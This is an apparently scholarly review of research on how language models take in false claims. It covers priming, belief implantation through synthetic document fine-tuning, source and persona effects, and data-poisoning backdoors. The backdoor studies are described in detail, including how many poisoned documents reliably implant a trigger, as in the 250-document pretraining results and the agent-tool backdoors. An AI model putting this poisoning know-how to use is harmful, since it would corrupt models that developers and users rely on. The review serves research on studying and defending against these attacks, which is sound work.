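A model can also apply a new claim where it does not belong, which Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. The study uses 1,320 short texts, each ending with one of twelve keywords: a colour, place, job or food. The 110 texts for each keyword range from plain true facts through fantastic stories and deliberate falsehoods to shuffled words.

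The researchers trained a model on one text at a time, starting afresh for each. During ordinary training, they replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches with that text. One text begins with a false statement about hurricanes and ends by linking joy to the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model tended to give vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

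Sun and colleagues measured the effect with a priming score. They took a set of unrelated sentence openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is", and computed

priming score = average over the openings of (probability of the keyword after training / probability of the keyword before training)

A score of one means no change on average. Because the score is a ratio, it can be high while the keyword remains rare. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, but the model would write the word only once in a thousand attempts. The researchers therefore also let the model generate text, and found that the keyword appeared more often. Openings on a different theme, such as jobs or countries, caused some priming, but much less.

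Sun and colleagues measured eight properties of the texts before training. The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model already gave to the keyword at the end of the text. Priming occurred when this probability was below about 0.001, with very little above that level. The pattern appeared in Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma, in Meta's Llama, and within each group of 110 texts that share a keyword. All the texts in such a group start from the same probabilities in the test sentences, so a small denominator in the ratio cannot explain the differences between them.

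Surprise, rather than falsehood, predicts how much a sentence leaks, so a true sentence with an unexpected ending should leak more than a false one with a predictable ending.

The relation between surprise and priming was already clear after three presentations of a text, even when the researchers showed it to the model only once every 20 batches. However, the text was one of only eight examples in its batch, while Chang and colleagues put each passage into one sequence out of 2,048. A web page presented three times during pretraining would have a much weaker effect on each update. When Sun and colleagues put the text in the prompt instead of training on it, the relation was also much weaker.

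### Two ways to reduce the leak

If a surprising keyword causes priming, making it less surprising should reduce the effect. Sun and colleagues tested this on the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, four for each keyword. They had another model rewrite each text to add intermediate steps leading up to the keyword. One original text abruptly gives vermilion as the main colour of a ripe banana. The rewritten version says that the banana is not the usual yellow but a bright red-orange, "more accurately described as vermilion". The claim is still false, but the words before "vermilion" now make it much easier for the model to predict.

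This rewriting cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. In PaLM 2, it worked better than either rewording and reordering the text or adding statements of what the claim would imply if true. The experiment is good evidence that surprise contributes to priming, although the rewriting also changed the length of the texts and most of their words.

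The second remedy changes the model's weights instead of the text. After training, the researchers undid the largest 8% of weight changes and kept the rest. In PaLM 2, the priming score fell by a median of 96%, while the model still largely remembered the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. Undoing only the largest 4% had a mild effect. The benefit of undoing the largest changes was unexpected, because earlier work had found that those were the ones worth keeping. Sun and colleagues had tried keeping only the largest 15%, which preserved both the memory of the text and the priming.

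Both remedies limit where a false claim spreads, but after either one, the model still tends to complete the original false sentence with the false word.

Sun and colleagues do not know why priming depends on surprise, and write that "the mechanism still eludes us". A natural explanation is that a surprising word needs a larger change in probability, as the gradient of the loss implies, and that this larger change also affects other contexts. In PaLM 2, the texts that the model learned fastest over the first five steps did cause more priming. In Gemma and Llama they did not, even though surprise predicted priming in those models too.

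### How deeply a model holds an implanted claim

A model may repeat a false claim when asked about it directly, yet drop it as soon as the user objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this difference in *Believe It or Not*. They define belief as how much a claim implanted by researchers behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining.

For each of 24 false claims, researchers described a world in which the claim was true and had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They added the same number of ordinary web texts and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on the mixture. The method is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

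Slocum and colleagues first tested whether training a model on a false claim affected its work on tasks that never mention the claim. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then pressured the model to reject the claim. They warned it that its training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text that made the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

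The last test used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. A standard probe learns to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, and the researchers then applied it to the implanted claims. They also ran a stricter probe on a smaller model. Its training data included examples of implanted claims, so it could use any difference that would identify an implanted claim it had not seen.

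The claims fell into four groups by plausibility, and the outcome depended strongly on the group.

| Type of claim | Example | Under pressure | Detected by the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually held | Never |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held | In two of five cases |
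| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually held | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The cake claim was much more robust. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering, extra reasoning time had almost no effect on the implanted claims. With the cake claim, the model noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

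The results for recent events need some caution because the researchers had picked surprising true events and reversed them. The false versions therefore sounded likely, and the untrained model already tended to favor them. Detection by the stricter probe also doesn't prove that a model "knows" a claim is false. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up traces of that difference.

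Slocum and colleagues also tried to predict which false claims the model would adopt. Before any training, they had the model choose between the true and the false answer and recorded the probability it gave the false one. That probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility on a ten-point scale predicted the results less well.

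Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, invented ones or none at all made no difference. It mattered much more that the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, more variety hardly changed the answers to direct questions but considerably improved the results on indirect tasks, which agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found for biographies.

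The amount of text was large compared with the other experiments. The claims typically began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and additional documents helped with the least plausible ones. Repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well for the more plausible claims but not for the implausible ones.

Models abandon a false claim more easily when it is only in the prompt than when they have been fine-tuned on it. Slocum and colleagues found that a well-written prompt could make an ordinary model use a false claim in its tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested an intermediate method, which keeps the claim in the prompt but trains the model to write documents that treat such claims as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model.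 In long conversations, however, the trained model abandoned claims in response to objections more easily than 25 comparison models, each fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single false fact.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model holds an implanted belief is no easier than checking whether it holds any other, a difficulty that affects all of these tests. The model may be playing a role that its training documents suggested, or it may assert the claim in one context and reject it in another, as with gravity. The pressure tests make it unlikely that the model is simply repeating the more plausible claims, but they cannot rule out that it is consistently playing a role.

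### Why surprising claims leak and plausible ones last

Sun and colleagues found that surprising texts spread further into other answers, while Slocum and colleagues found that plausible claims become more firmly established. The experiments measured different things after very different amounts of training, so these findings may not conflict.

| Study | Training on the new text | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
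| Chang and colleagues | One passage, once or ten times, in batches of 2,048 sequences | Log-probability of phrases from the passage or inferred from it |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | One or more biographies per person, over hundreds of passes | Share of questions answered correctly |
| Sun and colleagues | One text in 20 to 40 batches of eight | Relative change in one word's probability where it does not belong |
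| Slocum and colleagues | 40,000 documents about one claim, with as many web texts | Whether answers follow the claim where it is relevant, including under pressure |

An answer whose probability grows by a larger factor during training can still end up less likely than another answer. Suppose training raises the probability of a surprising answer from 0.001 to 0.05 and that of a plausible one from 0.3 to 0.9. The surprising answer is now fifty times as likely as before and the plausible one only three times, but users would see the plausible one far more often.

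Surprise and implausibility are also different properties. The name Zorgon for the prime minister of Mars is very surprising because nobody could guess it, but it contradicts nothing else the model has learned about Mars, whereas an inverse cube law of gravity contradicts much of what the model has learned. A surprising word may need large weight changes, which affect other contexts, while an implausible claim has to compete with everything in the weights that supports the truth. The gravity claim could therefore leak into many other contexts, yet the model could still abandon it when questioned. This explanation fits both sets of results, but testing it would require measuring leakage and resistance to pressure on the same claims after the same training.

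Plausible claims can leak too if a model is trained on them enough. When Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned models on the synthetic documents alone, the models brought up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. To counter this, they added the 40,000 web texts and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Together, these changes reduced the leak, and most of the claims still held up under pressure. The web texts were ordinary pages not chosen to contradict the claims, so they halved the poison rate but would have had little effect on the conditional share.

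## Training on contradictory texts: which falsehoods are filtered out and which remain

A corpus often contains both a false claim and its correction. For some falsehoods, trained models favor the correction more than its frequency in the corpus would predict, but for others they do not. Filtering here means this effect of training, not the quality filters that developers apply to web pages beforehand. Krestnikov measured the difference between the two kinds of falsehood in a single-author preprint, using small models and mathematical problems that each had a right and a wrong solution.

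### Scattered errors and a consistent false rule

The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. One problem asks for the simplest form of 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors, so this one might end in 2x + 11 and the next would have an unrelated error. In the other version, the wrong solutions apply the same false rule to every problem of a given type, which makes them a coherent falsehood. If the rule is to multiply only the first term in the brackets, 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5. A model that learned this rule could predict the wrong answer to a problem it had never seen.

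The obvious test is to check whether the model gives the right solution more probability than the wrong one, but this test exaggerates any preference for the truth. Imagine a model that has learned that half of all solutions contain an error, but not which error belongs to which problem. If ten errors are possible, it might give the right answer 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer then beats any single wrong one by ten to one, although the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its corpus. Krestnikov therefore adds up every wrong answer that the error-making program could have written:

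share of the correct answer = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers)

In the example, this gives 50 / (50 + 10 × 5), or 50%, which is neutral. Comparing the right answer with just one wrong answer would give 50 / (50 + 5), or 91%.

The correction makes a large difference to the results, shown here as the share of probability on the correct answer.

| Parameters | Random errors, against the one error in the corpus | Random errors, against all possible errors | One consistent false rule |
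|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the models' preference for the correct answer over random errors was 59.0%, nine points above the neutral 50%. Comparing the correct answer with a single error would have suggested an advantage three times as large. Models of every size showed no preference for the truth over one false rule. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probability, so the values just below 50% do not show a preference for the falsehood. Among solutions of equal length, the figure at 86 million parameters was 49.3%.

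The low values for small models in the middle column are also misleading, because small models spread some probability over answers that never occurred in training, and the new measure counts all of it as wrong. In a related test on a corpus with no false solutions, the smallest model scored only 64.1%, while the largest scored 99.7%. Krestnikov found almost the same result at 86 million parameters, 59.4%, on a second corpus in which each problem appeared with either a correct or an incorrect solution. On that corpus, the preference was already visible at 12 million parameters.

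### More copies of the error

Random errors and coherent falsehoods also have different effects as their share of the text grows. With four random errors for every correct solution, a neutral model would give the correct answer a probability of 20%, and the model with 86 million parameters gave it 36.1%. Its advantage over the neutral model was no smaller than with one error per correct solution. A coherent falsehood becomes more probable as it becomes more frequent. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the false answer was more probable than the correct one in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, this rose to 90%. These figures can't be distorted by probability being split among different wrong answers, because the rule produces only one wrong answer per problem.

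Krestnikov also had the models write their most probable solutions to 500 test problems. At 86 million parameters, those trained on random errors solved 52.8% correctly and those trained on the false rule 35.5%. Part of this gap probably comes from the same splitting that makes the two-way comparison unreliable. When many different errors split half of the probability, the correct answer can be the most probable one even if its own probability hasn't risen. This doesn't show that the model has a bias toward the truth, but it does help users of a chatbot that picks the most probable words.

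### When the model can predict the error

A false rule differs from random errors in several ways, so Krestnikov designed a test to isolate predictability. Each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed numbers. In one corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of the ten the rule added, so the model could learn to predict the wrong answer. In a comparison corpus, the program picked the wrong answer at random. The measure summed over the same set of possible wrong answers for both corpora.

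A model with 474 million parameters gave the correct answer 54.9% of the time with random choice, five points above neutral, and 43.4% of the time with the learnable choice, seven points below. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the model was correct about 49% of the time. The contrast between random and learnable errors held at all five model sizes, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

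In a direct comparison with the wrong answer that the digit pointed to, the correct answer still received nearly two thirds of the probability, so the below-neutral result does not mean that the model had adopted the false answer. Together, the two results imply that the model gave about 43% of the probability to the correct answer, about 24% to that wrong answer, and the remaining third to other wrong answers. Krestnikov notes that a model that was simply less sure of its arithmetic would also score below neutral. The two corpora did not contain the same problems, and the saved results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

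### The compression explanation and an exception

An earlier version of the preprint attributed the results to compression. Minimising cross-entropy is mathematically equivalent to finding the shortest encoding of the text. A true rule and a false rule both take little space to store, whereas the model has to memorise random errors problem by problem. A model that compresses well might therefore favour the true rule over random errors but not over a short false rule. If so, a false rule that requires more memorisation should lose more probability.

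Krestnikov tested this with false rules that stored between one and 64 numbers. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share rose as predicted, from 55.6% to 71.8%, when it was compared only with the wrong answer in the corpus. Its share fell slightly, to 51.3%, when all possible wrong answers were included, because models that had not learned the table had spread their probability over its entries. A second experiment, with two false rules instead of one, failed in the same way. The correct answer won 79% of comparisons instead of 47%, but its share of the probability stayed at 48%. Although the paper's title still calls truth a compression artifact, Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the work rather than a mechanism it has demonstrated.

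The rule that stored only one number is also an exception to the main result, so consistency alone doesn't guarantee that a falsehood keeps its share against the correct answer. The rule always adds the same amount to the first multiplication in a problem, which makes it as consistent as a false rule can be. Yet the correct answer got 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Unlike the other false rules, it corrupts only one step and leaves the rest of the solution correct, and Krestnikov offers no other explanation for the result.

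All of these models were small by current standards, and almost all of the evidence comes from mathematics. The preprint also includes a test on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, with every "France" changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo" in one corpus. The models gave the original paragraph a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs, which agrees with the result for false rules. But these models were trained from scratch on equal amounts of both versions, whereas a real corpus contains maps, timetables and travel reports that would contradict the replacement. The experiments show that the training objective alone does not necessarily favour the truth over a consistent alternative, but they do not show how much other text can help.

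### Style and agreement with other texts

Web texts that contradict each other usually differ in style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2 7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of facts and five in another style gave a different set. They then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the facts from a given style. Both sets were invented and appeared equally often, so a model with no preference for either style would score 50%.

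When training texts contradicted each other, the model favored facts in newspaper style over facts in the style of a novel 63.9% of the time, and over facts in social media posts 60.7% of the time. It favored correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones 59.5% of the time. Newspaper style kept its advantage over the novel even when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model was not just matching their style. Within one family of models, the preference for newspaper style over social media grew with model size.

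Li and colleagues suspected that models learn these preferences from how often a type of text agrees with the rest of the corpus. If novels often disagree with it and newspapers seldom do, a model can learn to give less weight to facts in the style of a novel. To test this, they attributed some biographies to invented newspapers from two groups. For one set of people, most of the unattributed texts agreed with the first group. For other people, the model saw only two conflicting texts, one from each group, and it tended to adopt the first group's version. When the unattributed texts supported both groups equally, it had no preference. The same method removed the existing preference for newspaper style over novels, and a ratio of nine to one in favour of the novels reversed it.

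The preference therefore depends on agreement with the majority of texts, which is a good guide to the truth only if most texts on the subject are right. The researchers showed this by fine-tuning models on artificial biographies, but they did not test whether models' style preferences from pretraining arose in the same way.

### Learning which source to rely on

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) removed differences in style altogether. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings such as "xyz" and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. The first kind was questions and answers about these strings, for example that xyz was a queen. The second was statements of who each string referred to, such as Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, one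 used only for statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that did not.

In a second stage, the model trained only on new statements, each carrying one of the two tags, and saw no questions about the new strings. It later answered questions about those strings better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so the first stage must have changed how strongly it learned from each kind of statement. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning.

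One possible mechanism is gradient similarity, a term in the formula for how one example affects another. After the first stage, the gradients of statements with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with those of the related questions, so an update on such a statement would also improve the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this only a partial explanation. They could not explain why, on direct questions about who a string referred to, the model learned more from statements with a new tag than from those with the reliable one.

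The effect can also favor false statements. In one variation, the reliable tag was right for only 95% of the people, and the unreliable tag was wrong for 95%. On direct questions about identity, the model learned the false statements with the reliable tag better than the true statements with the unreliable one. A model might therefore readily learn an occasional false claim from an outlet that is almost always accurate, although nobody has tested this on real news text.

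In a later paper in their *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li found that source labels can help a model store much more useful knowledge when useful text is scarce. They mixed invented biographies with seven times as much junk text. When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. Adding one special token to the start of every useful text limited the reduction to a factor of two, even though the model wasn't given the token's meaning. A web domain such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose.

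This is weaker evidence about falsehood than it may seem. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that text counted as useful in that experiment because the same people often reappeared in the corpus, not because the text agreed with other sources. A label might therefore also help a website that repeats the same false claims many times.

### Truthful and untruthful personas

A tag or domain name identifies one source, but no source is reliable on every subject. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group sources with common features into "personas". If a medical agency and a newspaper are both usually right and write in a similar way, a model can treat them as one kind of writer, even though they may cover different subjects. It could then apply what it learned about accuracy on one subject to another.

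In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on questions from *TruthfulQA* with true answers. On other questions from the same test, the share of answers that human judges rated truthful rose from 31.7% to 58.0%. Fine-tuning on false answers instead lowered it to 6.7%. The training and test questions were about different facts, so the model could not have learned the test answers from the training ones. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions did not improve truthfulness. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness again fell clearly after fine-tuning on false answers, from 54.2% to 30.7%, but the improvement from true answers was too small to be sure of.

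Part of the gain may come from the question format. Many questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so a model could improve by saying "no" more often. To control what a model could learn, Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on equations written by invented "agents". Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation began with a symbol for its agent.

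When the corpus contained a group of agents who were nearly always right, the model correctly generalised from another agent's good record on three operators to a fourth operator it had never seen that agent use. It failed to do this when every agent in the training group was right about some operators and wrong about others. Instead, it gave the agent with the perfect record the false meaning of the fourth operator, because the most similar agent in the training group used that meaning. Both versions of the corpus contained true equations for every operator, but only the first had a recognisable group of truthful agents.

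The model's internal activity also contained both the true and the false answer, whichever agent it was imitating. If large language models work the same way, fine-tuning may only change which answer they select. This would explain why about 160 examples improved Alpaca as much as four times that number did.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) shows that a model can learn to separate true statements from false ones even without named agents in the text. In the paper's artificial corpus, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. A very small model first memorised individual facts and only later, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false. The separation reduced its loss because a false statement early in a text made later false statements more likely.

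This process depends on falsehoods appearing together. A dozen well-known errors on every page of a conspiracy website would give a model ample evidence that the site is unreliable, but nothing around a single invented claim in an otherwise accurate article would mark it as false. Joshi and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their experiments whether a persona tracks truth or only superficial features that usually accompany it.

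### Text labelled as false

Limited evidence suggests that plainly telling a model a text is false helps less than one might expect if models can learn what a meaningless tag signifies. When Slocum and colleagues warned their fine-tuned models that the fine-tuning had included something false, belief in the implanted claims fell only slightly. However, that warning came after training and was not part of the documents.

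The tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used were part of the training text. Statements with the unreliable tag were always wrong, and questions and answers in the same training set contradicted them. The model still partly learned these statements, and it answered questions about the people they described slightly less accurately than if it had seen no statements about them. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced the tags with the ordinary words "is" and "is not". Direct questions about who a string referred to showed that the model had learned more from the "is" statements, but "is" had no advantage on questions about attributes, such as the country where the person lived. This experiment is only weak evidence, because they report it in a footnote without figures.

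A plausible reason is that the gradient from the sentence "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" still raises the probability of "arthritis" after "cracking your knuckles causes". The label is one more feature of the context, but a user who asks about knuckles will not repeat it. In the earlier example with four features, the question would share as many features with the labelled sentence as with an unlabelled one, so its score for "arthritis" would rise just as much. A larger model can learn that "myth" reverses the meaning of what follows, but it has to apply this to a question that doesn't contain the word. Pages that debunk a myth usually also give the right answer, and training on those sentences makes the false claim less likely, but a disclaimer alone gives the model no right answer to learn.

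### What makes a false body of text hard to filter

These mechanisms detect falsehood only indirectly, through signs that often accompany it, such as errors that vary unpredictably, a careless style, or a source that has disagreed with other texts. Scattered mistakes in forum posts may show all of these signs, but false articles would show hardly any if they agreed with each other, answered related questions predictably and read like newspaper reports.

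No experiment has yet combined these properties, so it is unclear whether their effects add up, and some may conflict. A website that is consistently wrong about many subjects agrees with itself but contradicts the rest of the corpus so often that a model could learn to discount it. A model may be more likely to learn a false claim from a source that is accurate about everything else. If that claim is also consistent, Krestnikov's results suggest that the amount of correct text on the same subject is the main remaining check on it.

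## Pretraining experiments: does more clean data weaken the poison?

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch and found that more clean data did not clearly weaken the poison. The same 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor in models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The poisoned documents were therefore a much smaller fraction of the larger models' training data. Researchers have done less work on false claims that need no trigger, and the results are more mixed.

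### The same 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget, so the corpora ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that much text. For each of these eight combinations of model and corpus size, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the corpus, and they ran each version with three random seeds.

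In the poisoned documents, ordinary text was followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, which researchers call a denial-of-service attack. This behaviour is easy to measure straight after pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests becomes visible only once the model has learned to refuse them. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant that the text was noticeably garbled.

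The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Because the poisoned documents were placed at random in the training data, every model had trained on about half of them by the midpoint of its training, and the backdoor emerged at a similar stage in all sizes. A model with 13 billion parameters therefore needed about as many poisoned documents as one with 600 million, even though its poisoned documents were spread through far more clean text.

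The "near-constant" number in the paper's title could still grow somewhat with model size. The results put it between 100 and 250 poisoned documents at every size, so it could be 110 for the smallest model and 240 for the largest. But if it had grown in proportion to the corpus, the largest model would have needed more than 2,000.

An earlier result by Zhang and colleagues roughly agrees with this range once its percentages are converted to token counts. Their models, which had 604 million to 7 billion parameters, also learned to write gibberish after a trigger, and all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The backdoor clearly worked at poison rates of 0.001% (one million tokens) and above. The next lower rate they tried was 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents contain about 168,000 tokens and 250 contain 420,000, both between these two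 amounts. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different kinds of gibberish, and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect only after the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

### Density, order and later clean training

Full pretraining runs take a lot of compute, so Souly and colleagues varied other factors by resuming pretraining from a published intermediate version of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained it on a mixture of clean and poisoned text, and this time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They changed both the fraction of poison in each poisoned batch and the number of clean batches in between, which gave overall poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Across these rates, the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

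Besides the number of poisoned examples, their share of each poisoned batch also mattered. When that share was higher, the model needed more poisoned examples before the trigger worked. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive updates that include poison, so packing many examples into one update would waste some of them.

In another test that fits this idea, the researchers took versions of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, from the middle and from near the end, and trained each on batches that contained only poison. Four batches were enough for a high success rate in every version. The latest version learned the backdoor as readily as the earliest, despite having trained on four times as much clean text. The four batches held about 4,100 sequences, many times the 250 documents in the main experiment, but the model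 and the behaviour were also different.

When Souly and colleagues followed the poisoned training with at least 1,700 steps on clean batches alone, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on the earlier mixture of clean and poisoned text, but they compared only three mixtures and found no clear pattern. In the version poisoned near the end of pretraining, the success rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, much as the probability of invented facts did in the experiments of Chang and colleagues. The clean training also made the backdoor more precise, because the model soon stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

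### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests normally but comply when a trigger followed them. The training set also contained ordinary instructions and untriggered harmful requests that the model should refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

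The researchers got a similar result when they taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The attack reached a success rate of 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set but 0.09% of the largest.

To summarise these results, an automated search looked for a simple formula that matched them. With n examples in total, k of them poisoned, it found

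success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^k)

To find how many poisoned examples give a success rate s, one solves this for k:

k = ln(ln(n / 2) / ln(1 / s)) / ln(1 / 0.9)

The size of the training set appears inside two logarithms, so it has very little effect on k. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples increases k by only about 17%. Souly and colleagues caution that many formulas could fit results over this range and that small changes in the data can lead the search to a different one. The formula summarizes the experiment but is not a reliable way to predict results with a billion examples.

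The learning rate made a much larger difference. With 1,000 examples in total, reducing it to a sixteenth of its highest value increased the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. So two developers with identical data could get quite different results if they used different learning rates.

Order mattered in fine-tuning as well. When Llama trained on the poisoned examples first and ordinary instructions afterward, the attack's success rate dropped to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. When the poison came last, 100 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work, but smaller numbers often failed. In this order, the attack needed more poison after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000, so earlier clean data can make a backdoor harder to learn. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

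### Backdoors that affect actions

Writing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours. Two 2026 studies examined backdoors in agents, which are models that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions.

*SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, 161 times to see when it would learn to make a hidden call to other software. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the trigger worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when the poison made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The success rate showed no steady trend as the poisoned fraction increased.

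This replicates the main finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. The number needed was over ten times that in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments. The model, training settings and definition of success also differed, so the complexity of the behaviour may explain only part of the gap.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) is closer to the original experiment because it puts the poison into pretraining. Models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens. With 250 poisoned documents and a trigger made of ordinary text, the backdoor scored zero at all three sizes after each stage of later training. It also scored zero at the two smaller sizes with a rare string as the trigger. These scores include a lenient test that allows 32 attempts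 at each task.

The zeros show that 250 documents are not always enough. They do not directly contradict Souly and colleagues, because the models were scored after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The models may never have learned the behaviour, or they may have learned it in pretraining and lost it in post-training. The poisoned documents were probably also shorter. If the listed poison rates are fractions of tokens, the 250 documents contained about 40,000 to 50,000 tokens in total, roughly a tenth of the amount that worked in the gibberish attack.

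### False claims that compete with clean text

The belief-manipulation experiment of Zhang and colleagues is closer to the problem of false web pages, because it had no trigger and its claims competed with ordinary text about the same subjects. The researchers used 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer, and 50 product comparisons, such as whether HP or Epson makes more reliable printers. For each comparison, they wrote 50 questions and put 40 of them into the poisoned text with answers that always favoured the same side, which was the wrong one in the factual comparisons. They used the other ten to test whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring that side.

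After pretraining with 0.1% poison and the later training on clean conversations, models of every size favoured the planted side more often than unpoisoned models did, for facts as well as products. In one sample answer, the seven-billion-parameter model described Texas as slightly smaller than California and gave areas for both states that were far too low.

The poison in this experiment was very concentrated. It made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons. That works out to about a million tokens per comparison and 25,000 per training question, so short dialogues must have recurred many times. Zhang and colleagues did not try smaller amounts for false beliefs or vary the amount of accurate text about the same subjects. Their result shows that a model can learn a false claim despite normal competition from clean text, but does not show how much clean text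 would cancel it.

A medical study by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, tested a much smaller amount. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital system, describes it as a simulated attack on the Pile, a widely used public training corpus. The team replaced some of the training text with false medical articles written by a language model. Their main result for vaccine misinformation, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, was that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) increased harmful content by 4.8%. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles.

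This increase is modest compared with the gibberish experiment, where fewer than half as many tokens changed almost everything the model wrote after the trigger. One plausible reason is that the corpus also contained accurate text about vaccines. But the two experiments measured such different outcomes that comparing them can't show how much the accurate text mattered. A general test of medical harm also includes many answers that a given false article would not affect.

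According to NYU Langone, the most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not reveal which models had trained on the false articles. The researchers therefore propose screening a model's answers by comparing its statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical terms. In the simulation, this method caught 91.9% of the harmful items.

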